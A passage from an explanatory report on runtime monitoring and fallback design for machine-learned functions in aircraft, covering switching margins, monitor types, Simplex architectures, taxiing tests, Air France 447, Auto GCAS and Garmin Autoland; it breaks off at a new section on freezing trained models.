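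Suppose an aircraft is descending at 20 m/s and must stay above a floor of 150 m. Its backup can reduce the rate of descent by 5 m/s every second, so it needs four seconds to stop the descent. The aircraft descends at an average of 10 m/s during that time and loses 40 m. (The loss is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the initial rate of descent and *a* the deceleration.) The recoverable states at 20 m/s are therefore those at 190 m or higher. At 170 m the aircraft is still above the floor, but the backup can no longer keep it there.

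A delay of one second, which includes the interval between checks, costs another 20 m. The altitude reading may also be 10 m too high. The monitor must therefore switch when the indicated altitude falls to

150 + 40 + 20 + 10 = 220 m.

If the altimeter reads 10 m too high, the true altitude at that moment is 210 m. The aircraft drops to 190 m during the delay and levels off exactly at the floor.

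| Rate of descent | Height lost while stopping | Height lost in delay | Altitude error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 10 m | 10 m | 180 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 20 m | 10 m | 220 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 30 m | 10 m | 280 m |
| 40 m/s | 160 m | 40 m | 10 m | 360 m |

The stopping distance grows with the square of the rate of descent, so a single fixed alarm height would be too low for fast descents or needlessly high for slow ones. The figures also assume the rate of descent stays constant during the delay. If the learned function could increase it from 20 to 23 m/s during that one-second delay, the aircraft would lose 21.5 m before the backup acted and 52.9 m afterwards, and the monitor would have to switch at about 234 m.

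These margins cause unnecessary interventions. The monitor takes control from a learned function that would have started levelling off at 215 m and safely stopped descending at 175 m. Better sensors and a faster or stronger backup make these interventions less common. Reducing the margins without improving the equipment would remove the guarantee.

An aircraft's full state has many more variables than height and rate of descent, which makes *R* difficult to calculate. Nesti and colleagues describe several methods for doing so. For a simple system, engineers can use Lyapunov analysis, which finds an energy-like quantity that keeps falling and so proves that a controller will settle the system. The resulting region is never larger than the true one, so any inaccuracy is on the safe side. Reachability analysis calculates which states the system could reach from its present one, but for a complex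 system it may need more memory and processing than an onboard computer has. For the rover, where the hazards were hard to express in equations, Nesti and colleagues used a simple envelope of limits such as maximum speed and distance from obstacles.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back, and simply reversing the switching rule works badly. In the example, once the backup has levelled the aircraft off, the rate of descent is zero and the threshold has fallen to 160 m. The monitor would then return control to the learned function after a climb of only a few metres. If the fault is still there, the function pushes the nose down again and the backup takes over again. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable, even if each is stable alone. The usual remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the condition for taking control and the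 condition for returning it. The monitor might wait until the aircraft is above 300 m and the learned function's commands have been acceptable for ten seconds. It could also leave the backup in control after a second intervention, but the aircraft would then be without the learned function for the rest of the flight.

### What a monitor can examine

The descent monitor checks only the aircraft's state. It therefore reacts to a dangerous descent whatever the cause, but it gives no warning until the aircraft approaches the edge of *R*. Other monitors check for earlier signs of trouble in or around the learned function.

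| What the monitor checks | Example of an alarm | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Image is almost black | A clear image that the network misreads |
| Outputs | Estimated position jumps 30 m between images | A wrong answer that looks plausible |
| Operational design domain | Separate sensor detects fog | Conditions that nobody listed, and errors inside the domain |
| The model's own uncertainty | Network reports low confidence | An error made with high confidence |
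| Aircraft state | Descent too fast for the height | Errors that have not yet moved the aircraft |

Simple input checks, such as whether a value is in range, are easy to assure but give little indication of whether the output will be right. Fenn and colleagues explain that a monitor could predict this only if it contained a good account of how the learned function turns inputs into outputs, which engineers lack for a neural network. Monitoring the outputs avoids this problem but requires someone to define a safe output. A turn of 20 degrees to the left might be right in one situation and fatal in another, and a monitor without access to the inputs cannot distinguish the two situations. If the network runs faster than the monitor, the monitor may also compare an output with data from the wrong moment.

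A domain monitor works best with its own sensors. If developers trained a network on clear days, a monitor with a visibility sensor can disconnect it in fog even when the network processes the camera image as normal. Fenn and colleagues caution that this helps only as far as developers understand which conditions degrade the network. They also note that a monitor may have to reject the network in regions of the domain where tests showed poor performance. Developers often find those regions during the network's development, which may be less rigorous than the monitor's assurance level requires.

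Many networks give a confidence score with each answer, and some designers want to use it to adjust safety margins: the higher the score, the narrower the margin. Fenn and colleagues object that a network can give a wrong answer with a high confidence score when the input is unexpected. They think aviation regulators are unlikely to accept the idea in its present form for functions at the higher assurance levels, because fail-safe design requires margins against unforeseen conditions.

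Combining several kinds of monitor catches more errors but also adds up their false alarms. If a camera takes 30 images a second and an image monitor wrongly rejects one in 10,000, it raises a false alarm about every five and a half minutes. Requiring ten rejections in a row would remove most isolated false alarms, but sun glare that lasts several seconds would still set off the alarm. The wait also adds a third of a second, in which an aircraft descending at 20 m/s loses almost 7 m of height, and the designer must add that height to the switching threshold.

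Missed detections are harder to measure, because the relevant rate is for errors the function actually makes in service. A monitor that catches 99% of artificially darkened images may do much worse on the wet, reflective runways that confuse the network.

### Why perception is harder to check than control

If a learned controller commands a steep descent, the monitor can take the current height and speed from conventional instruments, use the laws of motion to calculate where the command would lead, and reject it if necessary. The monitor only has to recognise an approaching limit, not fly the aircraft well.

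Suppose a learned camera system reports that the aircraft is two metres left of the runway centreline. The value is plausible, so a monitor cannot verify it from the number alone. It needs another estimate of the position, and if that estimate must also come from an image, the monitor may need perception as good as the learned system's.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain the difference by splitting a system's model of the world into two parts. One describes how things move, and engineers can write it down and check it. The other describes what is currently around the vehicle, and in many autonomous systems it comes from machine learning. A monitor that tests actions against a wrong model of the surroundings will approve unsafe actions. They contrast a self-driving car with a drone that must stay within a fixed block of airspace. Conventional navigation equipment can determine the drone's position,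 so its monitor needs no learned perception.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs only has to recognise that an image is unlike the training data, without working out the right answer. But many of these monitors are themselves learned, as Fenn and colleagues point out. One common type is a second network that learns from the training set to compress and rebuild images, and raises an alarm when a rebuilt image differs too much from the original. Nobody can trace its weights to requirements either. It may reject a strange-looking runway that the main network reads correctly, or accept a familiar-looking one that the main network misreads. Fenn and colleagues consider errors on familiar-looking inputs especially difficult to guard against, since a designer cannot specify a monitor for errors that nobody has yet seen.

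The decision to switch can be learned too. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus and his co-authors (2020) trained a program by trial and error to decide when to hand over to the backup, and in their experiments it consistently performed better than a switch designed by hand. A learned switch may reduce unnecessary interventions, but it puts a learned component where the safety argument depends on an assured one. Fenn and colleagues suggest that mathematically verifying a small learned switch might be feasible if engineers can specify the switching logic precisely.

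Giving the monitor a simpler task, as with the car's safety system, can help here too. A landing system needs a precise position, but its monitor may only need to check that the aircraft is inside a safe corridor, which a less accurate instrument can do. Designers can also change how the vehicle is used. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, so it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians and other traffic.

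Bloomfield and Rushby add that the main system has to allow for a simple monitor's behaviour to limit false alarms, and sometimes choose a worse manoeuvre that will not set the monitor off. A car might have to steer round a cardboard box that it could safely drive over, because the emergency system would brake for the box. Engineers therefore have to design the two systems together, which makes it harder to keep them independent.

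### Monitored networks on the runway and in the air

The best-known aviation experiments concern taxiing. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the runway centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline, and a conventional controller uses these estimates to steer. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one such network, which takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels from a wing-mounted camera and has around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

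In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested an experimental Boeing system of this type in the X-Plane flight simulator. Their software automatically searched for conditions that would make the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the system using these findings eliminated several of these failures and improved overall performance. Retraining could not show that no other failures remained, which is the reason for adding a monitor.

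Boeing's taxiing work also served a programme called Assured Autonomy, run by DARPA, the American military research agency. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes a demonstration in which Collins Aerospace surrounded a centreline network with four monitors:

- A satellite-navigation monitor adds up velocity measurements to estimate how far the aircraft has moved sideways. It is the preferred source.
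- A conventional vision program finds the centreline by detecting edges and patterns. It takes over when satellite navigation is missing or less accurate, and it also resets the satellite monitor's position.
- An inertial monitor works from measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate that the other two last provided. It serves when both are unavailable.
- A confidence monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data.

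A selector continually picks the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a second component commands normal speed, slow or halt. Software tools generated both components from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. The commands depend on where the aircraft is and where it would stop if it braked. This is the switching rule from the descent example, applied to a runway edge.

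The intermediate "slow" command is meant to prevent unnecessary stops on the runway. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 25 knots (12.9 m/s) with its nose 5 degrees off the runway direction, and it can brake at 2 m/s². It needs about 41 m to stop and drifts 3.6 m sideways in that distance. At half the speed, it needs only 10 m and drifts 0.9 m. Slowing down therefore increases the range of positions from which the aircraft can stop before leaving the runway, and it gives the network and monitors time to improve their estimates.

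The team trained the network badly to produce unsafe behaviour. One version was trained only on morning images and had to taxi at four in the afternoon, when the light is different. Another was trained only on afternoon images and ran at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. Assured Autonomy also describes the demonstration on its website as using a learned component with a simulated defect.

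This shows that the arrangement can work against a gross and well-understood defect. Cofer gives no rates for missed detections or false alarms, and the errors of a network trained at the wrong time of day are easier to detect than those of one that is right on almost every image. The network and the conventional vision monitor also share weaknesses. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), which analyses an aircraft taxiing on a wet runway at dusk, lists obscured centreline markings among the causes of a dangerous sideways deviation, and such markings could make both fail together. The inertial monitor would be unaffected, but its errors build up over time, so without satellite navigation it can support only a short period of taxiing before the aircraft has to stop.

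The design handles the return of control rather well. The confidence monitor lets the network recover from a temporary slow or halt command once the images again resemble the training data. It does not have to keep the aircraft on the runway, and if it is wrong, the position monitors can intervene again. The aircraft may then stop and start repeatedly, which is inconvenient on a taxiway but would be a serious problem in the air. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* also combines design-stage analysis of a centreline network with monitoring in operation, in this case to help meet EASA's objectives for machine learning.

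An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so testing a monitored network in flight requires more layers of protection. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the safety of a planned test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft as wingman to another. The candidate aircraft were the X-62A VISTA, which has its own safety trips for experimental controllers, and a modified Learjet. Runtime assurance would prevent the two aircraft from colliding and keep the wingman inside a fixed area, and a safety pilot could take over at any time. The team would first run every scenario in simulation.

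The plan includes flights in which a scripted controller replaces the network to test collision avoidance and the area boundary. This is sensible because a script can fly straight at a limit from many directions, while a good network might rarely go near one. These tests can reveal missed detections near known limits, and ordinary flights can then show how often the monitor intervenes unnecessarily. The analysis preceded the flights, so it has no results on missed detections or unnecessary interventions.

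### Letting the monitor use learned outputs

Conventional safety rules forbid a monitor from relying on learned outputs. The monitor often intervenes too much as a result, because it lacks information that the learned system has. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose a limited exception. They developed the method for road vehicles and tested it only in simulation.

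They build on an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which guards a car against obstacles that its learned system fails to detect. The monitor runs a conventional geometric algorithm on lidar data. The algorithm is certain to detect any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and settings. Engineers can use this to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the monitor has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for an object beside the car's path.

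Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the monitor and the learned planner. When the monitor finds that a planned action would be unsafe, it first sends the obstacle's location to the planner and requests a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it; otherwise, the car brakes. Requesting a new plan is fairly uncontroversial, because the monitor checks whatever the planner proposes. The proof requires that the check never approves an unsafe action, that braking is always available and always leaves the car in a recoverable state, and that the car stays within the conditions engineers designed the monitor for.

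The bolder change lets the monitor use the learned system's lane boundaries. The monitor then brakes for an obstacle in the vehicle's own lane, only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Bansal and colleagues allow this only if the lane detector is independent of the obstacle detector that the monitor guards, meaning that neither uses the other's output, directly or through other components. They bar the monitor from using anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because a single fault there could disable both the detector and the monitor. They also bar outputs that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

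Under these conditions, if only the obstacle detector fails, the car is as safe as it was under Perception Simplex. The result changes if the lane detector fails as well. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to unsafe driving by itself, *f*₂ the probability that an undetected obstacle does so when no monitor intervenes, and *f*₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the monitor. With both detectors faulty, the probability of unsafe driving is

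- *f*₁ with Perception Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ with Synergistic Simplex,
- *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ with no monitor.

If *f*₁ is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5, these come to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The new design then loses half of the monitor's benefit. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase, arguing that neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails and that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes.

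In the first experiment in the CARLA driving simulator, the learned system failed to detect a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Without a monitor, the car collided in all ten runs. With either monitor it never collided, but it also never completed the route, because each run ended when the car had braked to a stop. In the second experiment, the obstacle stood in the next lane, close to the car's path, and the car never hit it. The car completed every run without a monitor. Perception Simplex, the older monitor, stopped it unnecessarily in nine runs out of ten, and the lane information used by Synergistic Simplex cut this to three.

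A separate test of replanning used another simulator, nuPlan, because the learned driving system in CARLA could not accept the monitor's constraints. The car got past the obstacle and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs. It succeeded when the planner began to change lanes before the car reached the point at which the monitor had to brake.

The CARLA tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic. The researchers assumed that obstacles did not move, that sensors never failed and that lane detection was always correct. The experiments therefore measured how much the lane information reduces unnecessary braking, but not what happens when that information is wrong.

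Independence is the assumption that matters most for aircraft. Bansal and colleagues define it by the flow of data between components, so two detectors can count as independent even if they share the same camera and lidar. Glare or heavy rain could still make both fail at once, just as separately written programs failed on the same difficult inputs. A wrong lane boundary could then lead the monitor to ignore an obstacle that Perception Simplex would have braked for. An aircraft designer might want to use the method, for instance, to let a runway-obstacle monitor disregard vehicles on a parallel taxiway. This would require measuring how often the two learned outputs fail together and finding a substitute for the emergency stop, which Synergistic Simplex uses whenever replanning fails.

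## What the aircraft falls back to

A car with a faulty lane detector is usually safer stopped, but an aeroplane has to keep moving to stay up, so its safe default is nearly always another way of flying. How safe that is depends on the phase of flight, the fuel left and what surrounds the aircraft.

The safe response to a failed landing camera depends on when it fails, and a rule such as "if the camera fails, climb" covers only one of three cases. In cruise, the crew has plenty of time and need not do anything yet. At 60 metres above the runway, the aircraft should usually climb away, provided it has fuel for another approach and there is no high ground ahead. Once the wheels are down and the brakes are on, climbing away is about the worst option, and the aircraft should keep straight and stop.

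### Fail-passive and fail-operational designs

A fail-passive function disconnects when it fails, without disturbing the aircraft. A fail-passive automatic landing system, for example, leaves the aircraft in trim and on its flight path for the pilot to take over. A fail-operational function continues after a failure with whatever still works. Fail-operational landing systems have an "alert height", often 100 or 200 feet. If a channel fails above that height, the crew can still abandon the approach, and if one fails below it, the remaining channels complete the landing.

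Two channels and a comparator make a fail-passive system. Three channels with a voter are fail-operational for the first failure and usually fail-passive for the second.

Automation can disconnect safely only if something else can take over, and in most aircraft the pilot does. In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a study for NASA of aircraft with smaller crews, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) point out that current safety analyses largely assume that disconnecting the automation is safe. They expect designers to need fail-operational automation, which keeps working after a failure, once aircraft have a single pilot who may be busy fighting a cockpit fire.

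Safety requirements are much harder to meet when an aircraft depends on a function throughout the flight, partly because the exposure time is longer. Analysts can often assume that a function is critical for only the few minutes of a landing. If it fails once in a million hours and matters for three minutes, the risk per flight is 5 × 10⁻⁸. If the aircraft depends on it throughout a ten-hour flight, the risk is 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times higher.

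Learned functions fit a fail-passive design better than a fail-operational one, because nothing has to replace them immediately when they fail. A fail-operational design needs a second function that can do the same job, and a second neural network may fail on the same images as the first.

### The defaults compared

| Default | Typical trigger | What must still work | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
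| Worst-case value | Estimate too uncertain | A known worst case and a trustworthy uncertainty figure | Errors in both directions are harmful |
| Simpler control law | Loss of sensors that the full law needs | Control surfaces, basic sensors | Crew relies on protections that have gone |
| Handover to the pilot | Automation reaches its limits | An alert pilot with usable instruments | Surprise, heavy workload, little time |
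| Levelling off | Lost guidance, or a descent too close to a floor | Attitude sensing, thrust | Rising ground, other traffic, icing |
| Go-around (abandoning the landing and climbing) | Guidance lost or in dispute on approach | Engines, a clear climb path, fuel | Low fuel, or wheels already on the runway |
| Holding or returning home | Closed runway, lost radio link | Navigation, fuel or battery | Headwind, bad weather, low reserves |
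| Automatic landing | Pilot does not respond | Navigation, controls, a long enough runway | Blocked runway, damaged aircraft |
| Ending a drone's flight | Drone is leaving its permitted area and cannot turn back | An independent cut-off, perhaps a parachute | People or traffic below |

Levelling off gives an aircraft more time but does little else. A multirotor drone can also hover, which is the closest equivalent in flight to stopping a car, although hovering drains the battery. Even a good default is useless if nothing triggers it. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a learned drone controller that brakes or holds position when several prediction networks disagree. The paper traces 27 crashes that happened without a separate protective shield, and the fallback was not active in the last second before any of them. The prediction networks shared one image encoder, so if the encoder misread an unfamiliar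 scene, they could all agree on a wrong prediction.

An aircraft loses height at the start of a go-around before it begins to climb. An airliner on a normal approach at 72 m/s sinks at about 3.8 m/s. If detection and response take two seconds, and the aircraft then slows its descent by 1 m/s every second, it loses about 15 m before it starts to climb. If a fault appears below that height, the wheels may touch the runway during the go-around. In Dubai in 2016, the crew of Emirates flight 521 tried to go around just after touching down. The go-around switch no longer advanced the engines once the wheels had touched, so the thrust stayed at idle and the Boeing 777 sank back onto the runway. Rushby cites the crash in his lecture slides, *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, when he argues that a monitor's assessment of the aircraft's situation must be unequivocal.

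Whether a drone can return home depends on the wind as well as the battery. A drone that flies at 15 m/s through the air and is 6 km from home needs just under seven minutes to return in still air, but 20 minutes against a 10 m/s headwind. If it always turns back at the same battery level, it will therefore run out of power before reaching home on some days. A rule that allows for the wind needs a wind estimate that still works after the failure.

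Ending the flight is the last resort for a drone with nobody on board. The system that ends the flight needs its own power and command path, because whatever disabled the autopilot may also have disabled the equipment around it. Without air resistance, a 10 kg drone whose motors stop at 100 m would hit the ground with about 9,800 joules of energy, and would travel about 70 m forward if it was moving at 15 m/s. A parachute that slows the fall to 5 m/s cuts the energy to 125 joules, but in a 10 m/s wind the drone drifts 200 m, so the operator has to keep a larger area clear.

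### Replacing an uncertain value

The mildest default changes one number and leaves the aircraft's manoeuvre alone. Fenn and colleagues call this "value overriding". It comes from research on road vehicles. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) describes a car following another closely. A learned component estimates how much grip the road gives the car in front. The dangerous error is an underestimate, because the car in front can then brake harder than the car behind expects.

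Without an allowance for acceleration, the safe gap is the follower's reaction distance plus its braking distance, minus the leader's braking distance. Suppose both cars travel at 25 m/s, and the follower reacts in half a second and can brake at 6 m/s². The follower then needs 64.6 m to stop. If the leader has the highest possible grip, a friction coefficient of 1.0, it stops in 31.9 m and the gap must be 32.7 m. If the learned component estimates a coefficient of 0.7, the gap can shrink to 19.1 m, which is enough if the estimate is correct but 13.6 m too short if the true coefficient is 1.0.

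Groß and colleagues propose four ways to handle this:

- An uncertainty supervisor compares the estimate's uncertainty with a fixed limit, and above the limit it substitutes the worst-case value, here 1.0.
- A safety margin selector receives a whole distribution and picks a value that is unlikely enough to be too low. If the limit is one in a thousand and the true grip has that chance of exceeding 0.85, the selector uses 0.85 and the gap is 27.1 m.
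- Adaptive versions of both also change the limit with the situation, so that they tolerate more uncertainty when a collision would do less harm, as at very low speed.

This approach is attractive because the car doesn't always have to operate under worst-case assumptions. Groß and colleagues caution that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 forbids developers from dividing driving situations so finely that the required level of safety falls.

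Fenn and colleagues doubt that this carries over to aircraft. Someone has to establish the worst-case value independently, so the method only works for quantities that have one. It works for braking distance on a runway, because engineers can assume the most slippery surface they allow. It doesn't work for estimating how far left or right of the centreline the aircraft is, because no position is the cautious one to assume. Angle of attack has the same problem, since a reading that is too high can make the aircraft pitch down, as on Qantas flight 72, and one that is too low can leave a stall undetected.

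The adaptive versions also need an estimate of how risky the current situation is. Existing sensors may supply this in some cases, but in general the estimate itself requires assured perception, which is what the designer was trying to achieve.

Fenn and colleagues mainly object to relaxing the worst case when the risk seems low. The margins exist for unforeseen conditions, and a low-risk situation is only one in which the designers foresee little trouble. Anyone who reduces the margin must therefore show that the aircraft behaves acceptably at every smaller margin, in all foreseeable conditions. They also warn of "practical drift". If the aircraft, the airport and air traffic control each give up a little margin for better performance, the whole system can move well away from the state that regulators approved while everyone still believes it is safe. The objection is much weaker against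 the plain uncertainty supervisor, which keeps the original worst case in reserve, although the supervisor also depends on an uncertainty figure that can be wrong.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, over the Atlantic at night, when ice crystals blocked its pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a simpler control law.

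Airbus computers normally calculate how to move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick movements, and they prevent the aircraft from stalling. This stall protection needs reliable air data. With less data, the computers fall back to a control law that still helps the pilot fly but drops some of the protections. At the simplest level, the stick moves the control surfaces directly. Each step down needs fewer sensors, which makes it a sensible default, but the crew has to realise which protections have gone.

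On flight 447, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft climbed and stalled. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

The automation detected inconsistent data and disconnected without a violent manoeuvre, as a fail-passive design requires. But it disconnected at a bad moment. Alves and colleagues explain that at cruising altitude, the speed below which the wing stalls is close to the speed above which the airflow over it breaks down and shakes the aircraft. They conclude that there was no truly safe way to fly without airspeed data. The recommended procedure was to hold pitch and thrust constant, which this crew did not do.

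Holding still was therefore the best default available, but the design relied on two surprised people to remember it. For a handover to work, the pilot must be conscious, know that control has changed hands and what the aircraft is doing, and have time to act. Human pilots announce a change of control aloud, saying "your airplane" and "my airplane", and Rushby thinks automation should do at least as much.

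### Rushby's objection, and the case for simple fallbacks

Rushby objects to when automation hands over control, as well as how. "Current automation gives up when things get difficult", he writes, so the pilot takes over in the conditions the computer could not handle. Alves and colleagues, including Rushby, think an automated system standing in for a second pilot must never give up.

Their first example is flight 447, where the system could have offered to hold the aircraft straight and level while the pilots looked for the fault. It might have done slightly better than the manual procedure by using the last good air data and the current speed over the ground. Their second example is United flight 232, which lost all its hydraulics in 1989, leaving the pilots to steer by giving the engines unequal thrust. An adaptive controller could do the same. But nobody could certify either behaviour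 as safe, because the situation would already be unsafe.

Alves and colleagues would therefore lower the certification requirements for these emergencies. Air traffic control would treat the aircraft as if a pilot had declared an emergency, and the system would stop pursuing the flight plan and try to land as soon as possible. They warn that developers might use the lower standard to avoid full certification in hard cases that deserve it, and that the aircraft might enter the emergency mode by mistake.

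The usual reply is that engineers can verify a simple fallback but not a complex one. *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design*, a web page about automatic safety systems, argues that at the strictest assurance level, the work of checking a system rises exponentially with its complexity, so designers should limit each safety system to one job, such as preventing a collision with the ground. A fallback that could cope with blocked probes, lost hydraulics and a damaged wing would be among the most complicated programs on board, and it would be used the least.

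A simple fallback may also perform worse than the function it replaces. Fenn and colleagues say that a "limp home" capability can be enough, depending on how often the aircraft will need it. A crude backup is easier to accept if it flies the aircraft for a few minutes a year than if it takes over whenever it rains.

Rushby accepts much of this. He also wants a simple monitor that checks the aircraft against the rules of safe flight, because "checking is much easier than doing". According to the statistical theory behind this idea, the chance of an undetected failure is at most the chance that the main system fails multiplied by the chance that the monitor contains a fault. If the main system fails once in 10,000 hours and engineers are 99% confident that the monitor is fault-free, the chance of an undetected failure is at most 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers can be that confident only if the monitor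 is simple enough to examine thoroughly. Rushby notes that false alarms are a danger as well as a nuisance.

But the theory assumes that the aircraft has a safe action to take when the monitor trips. Detection worked on flight 447, but even a perfect monitor would have had no certified fallback to switch to. Simplicity answers the objection only for failures that designers foresaw and found a safe response to.

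The two positions can be combined. An aircraft can have a simple, fully assured default for the foreseen cases, and a best-effort mode for when that default no longer applies. The best-effort mode would not count toward the safety calculation, since it only has to be better than doing nothing. The lock that keeps it off until then does need strict assurance, because an unnecessary switch to an uncertified controller would turn a normal flight into an emergency.

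### The F-16's ground collision avoidance

Simple fallbacks have had their clearest success in fighter aircraft. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have blacked out under high acceleration, lost their sense of which way is up or fixed their attention on a target. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Elsewhere, the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) gives the same share of deaths but attributes roughly half of F-16 losses to ground collisions.

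The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is conventional software. It uses satellite positioning and a stored terrain map to predict the aircraft's path. According to Air Force Reserve Command, when the predicted path touches the terrain profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

The system doesn't ask the pilot for permission. *Airplane Certification and its Effects on Digital Safety System Design* explains that whatever led the pilot into danger is probably still affecting them, and that another decision would add to their load in an emergency. It also says that not asking permission causes difficulty for the FAA, because the air transport system gives the pilot in command final responsibility for safety.

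Unnecessary interventions are much more objectionable when the system takes control without asking. Fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept taking control would disrupt the mission and lose their trust. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a nuisance-free recovery is "timely and aggressive", meaning it starts late and pulls hard.

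The two qualities depend on each other. If we ignore the roll and any delay, an aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 m/s loses about 135 m of height before a 5 g pull levels it off. At 2.5 g, the load airliner structures have to withstand in normal service, it would lose about 350 m. A fighter's system can therefore wait until almost no pilot would still be diving on purpose, while an airliner's would have to intervene at heights where a competent crew might be about to level off themselves. The success of Auto GCAS is partly due to the strength of the F-16.

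The rule against nuisance also limits when the system may act. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists requirements under "Do No Harm" and "Do Not Interfere". The recovery must not start during landing or aerial refuelling, at an excessive angle of attack or when the aircraft is too slow. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, choose the level of protection or switch the system off. If a supporting subsystem has failed, Auto GCAS must not act. The fallback is therefore also fail-passive, on the assumption that a false recovery in those conditions would be worse than none.

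Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that an F-16 made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours during one series of tests at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Few emergency systems are tested that many times, but this one could be because each test needed only a dive towards a known hill.

The latest count of saves comes from Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* quotes the head of the company's Israeli subsidiary as saying that the technology "has been credited with" saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The count deserves some caution because it comes from the manufacturer and because every save rests on a judgement that the pilot would not have recovered alone. That judgement is sometimes easy. In one case described by Air Combat Command, a student lost consciousness and the system pulled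 his jet out of a rapid descent, which his colleagues worked out with the help of the cockpit display recording. The US Navy evidently finds the record persuasive, as it is about to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS has to fly the aircraft for only a few seconds before returning control to the pilot. If the pilot is still unconscious, something else has to finish the flight.

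### Garmin's emergency landing

Garmin's Autoland can finish a flight without a pilot's help. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, plans a route around terrain and bad weather, and broadcasts its intentions by radio. It then lowers the flaps and landing gear, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* dates the first certification to May 2020, on a Piper M600. More than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models now carry it, and Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports one recorded activation in a real emergency.

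That was on 20 December 2025, and it did not go as the designers had expected. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the operator's account. A Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The system engaged automatically, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed the aircraft there safely.

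Neither pilot was incapacitated. They left the system engaged and watched it, ready to take over. According to their employer, they did this because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure. Meanwhile, the aircraft was broadcasting "pilot incapacitation" on the radio. The tower controller took it for an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. In a statement quoted in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)*, the FAA confirmed the landing and said that the pilot had lost communication with controllers and that the agency was investigating.

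One success in one attempt is weak statistical evidence. At 95% confidence, it is compatible with a system that works only one time in 20, so the case for Autoland still rests mainly on its certification. But the flight shows that a default mode can land an aircraft and bring it to a stop in poor weather, which neither a handover nor a pull-up can do.

It also exposed a weakness in the design. The operator called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)" and gave this as one reason the crew left it engaged. The pilots could either let the system carry out the whole emergency landing, including its mistaken announcement, or fly the aircraft themselves. They might have preferred to let it fly while they handled the radio and looked for the fault, which is the division of labour that Alves and colleagues want for a crew of one human and one machine. Garmin could add such a mode, but engineers would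 then have to verify every way of entering and leaving it, and a passenger whose pilot was unconscious would have to be able to ignore the new mode.

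## Freezing a learned model before flight

Auto GCAS and Autoland are conventional programs, which stay the same until somebody installs a new version. A trained network is this stable only if its developers stop training it, freeze the result and move it into the aircraft's computer without changing its behavior. The move takes much of the work, because the trained network and the program that runs in flight are usually separate pieces of software on different machines.

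### From the training computer to the aircraft

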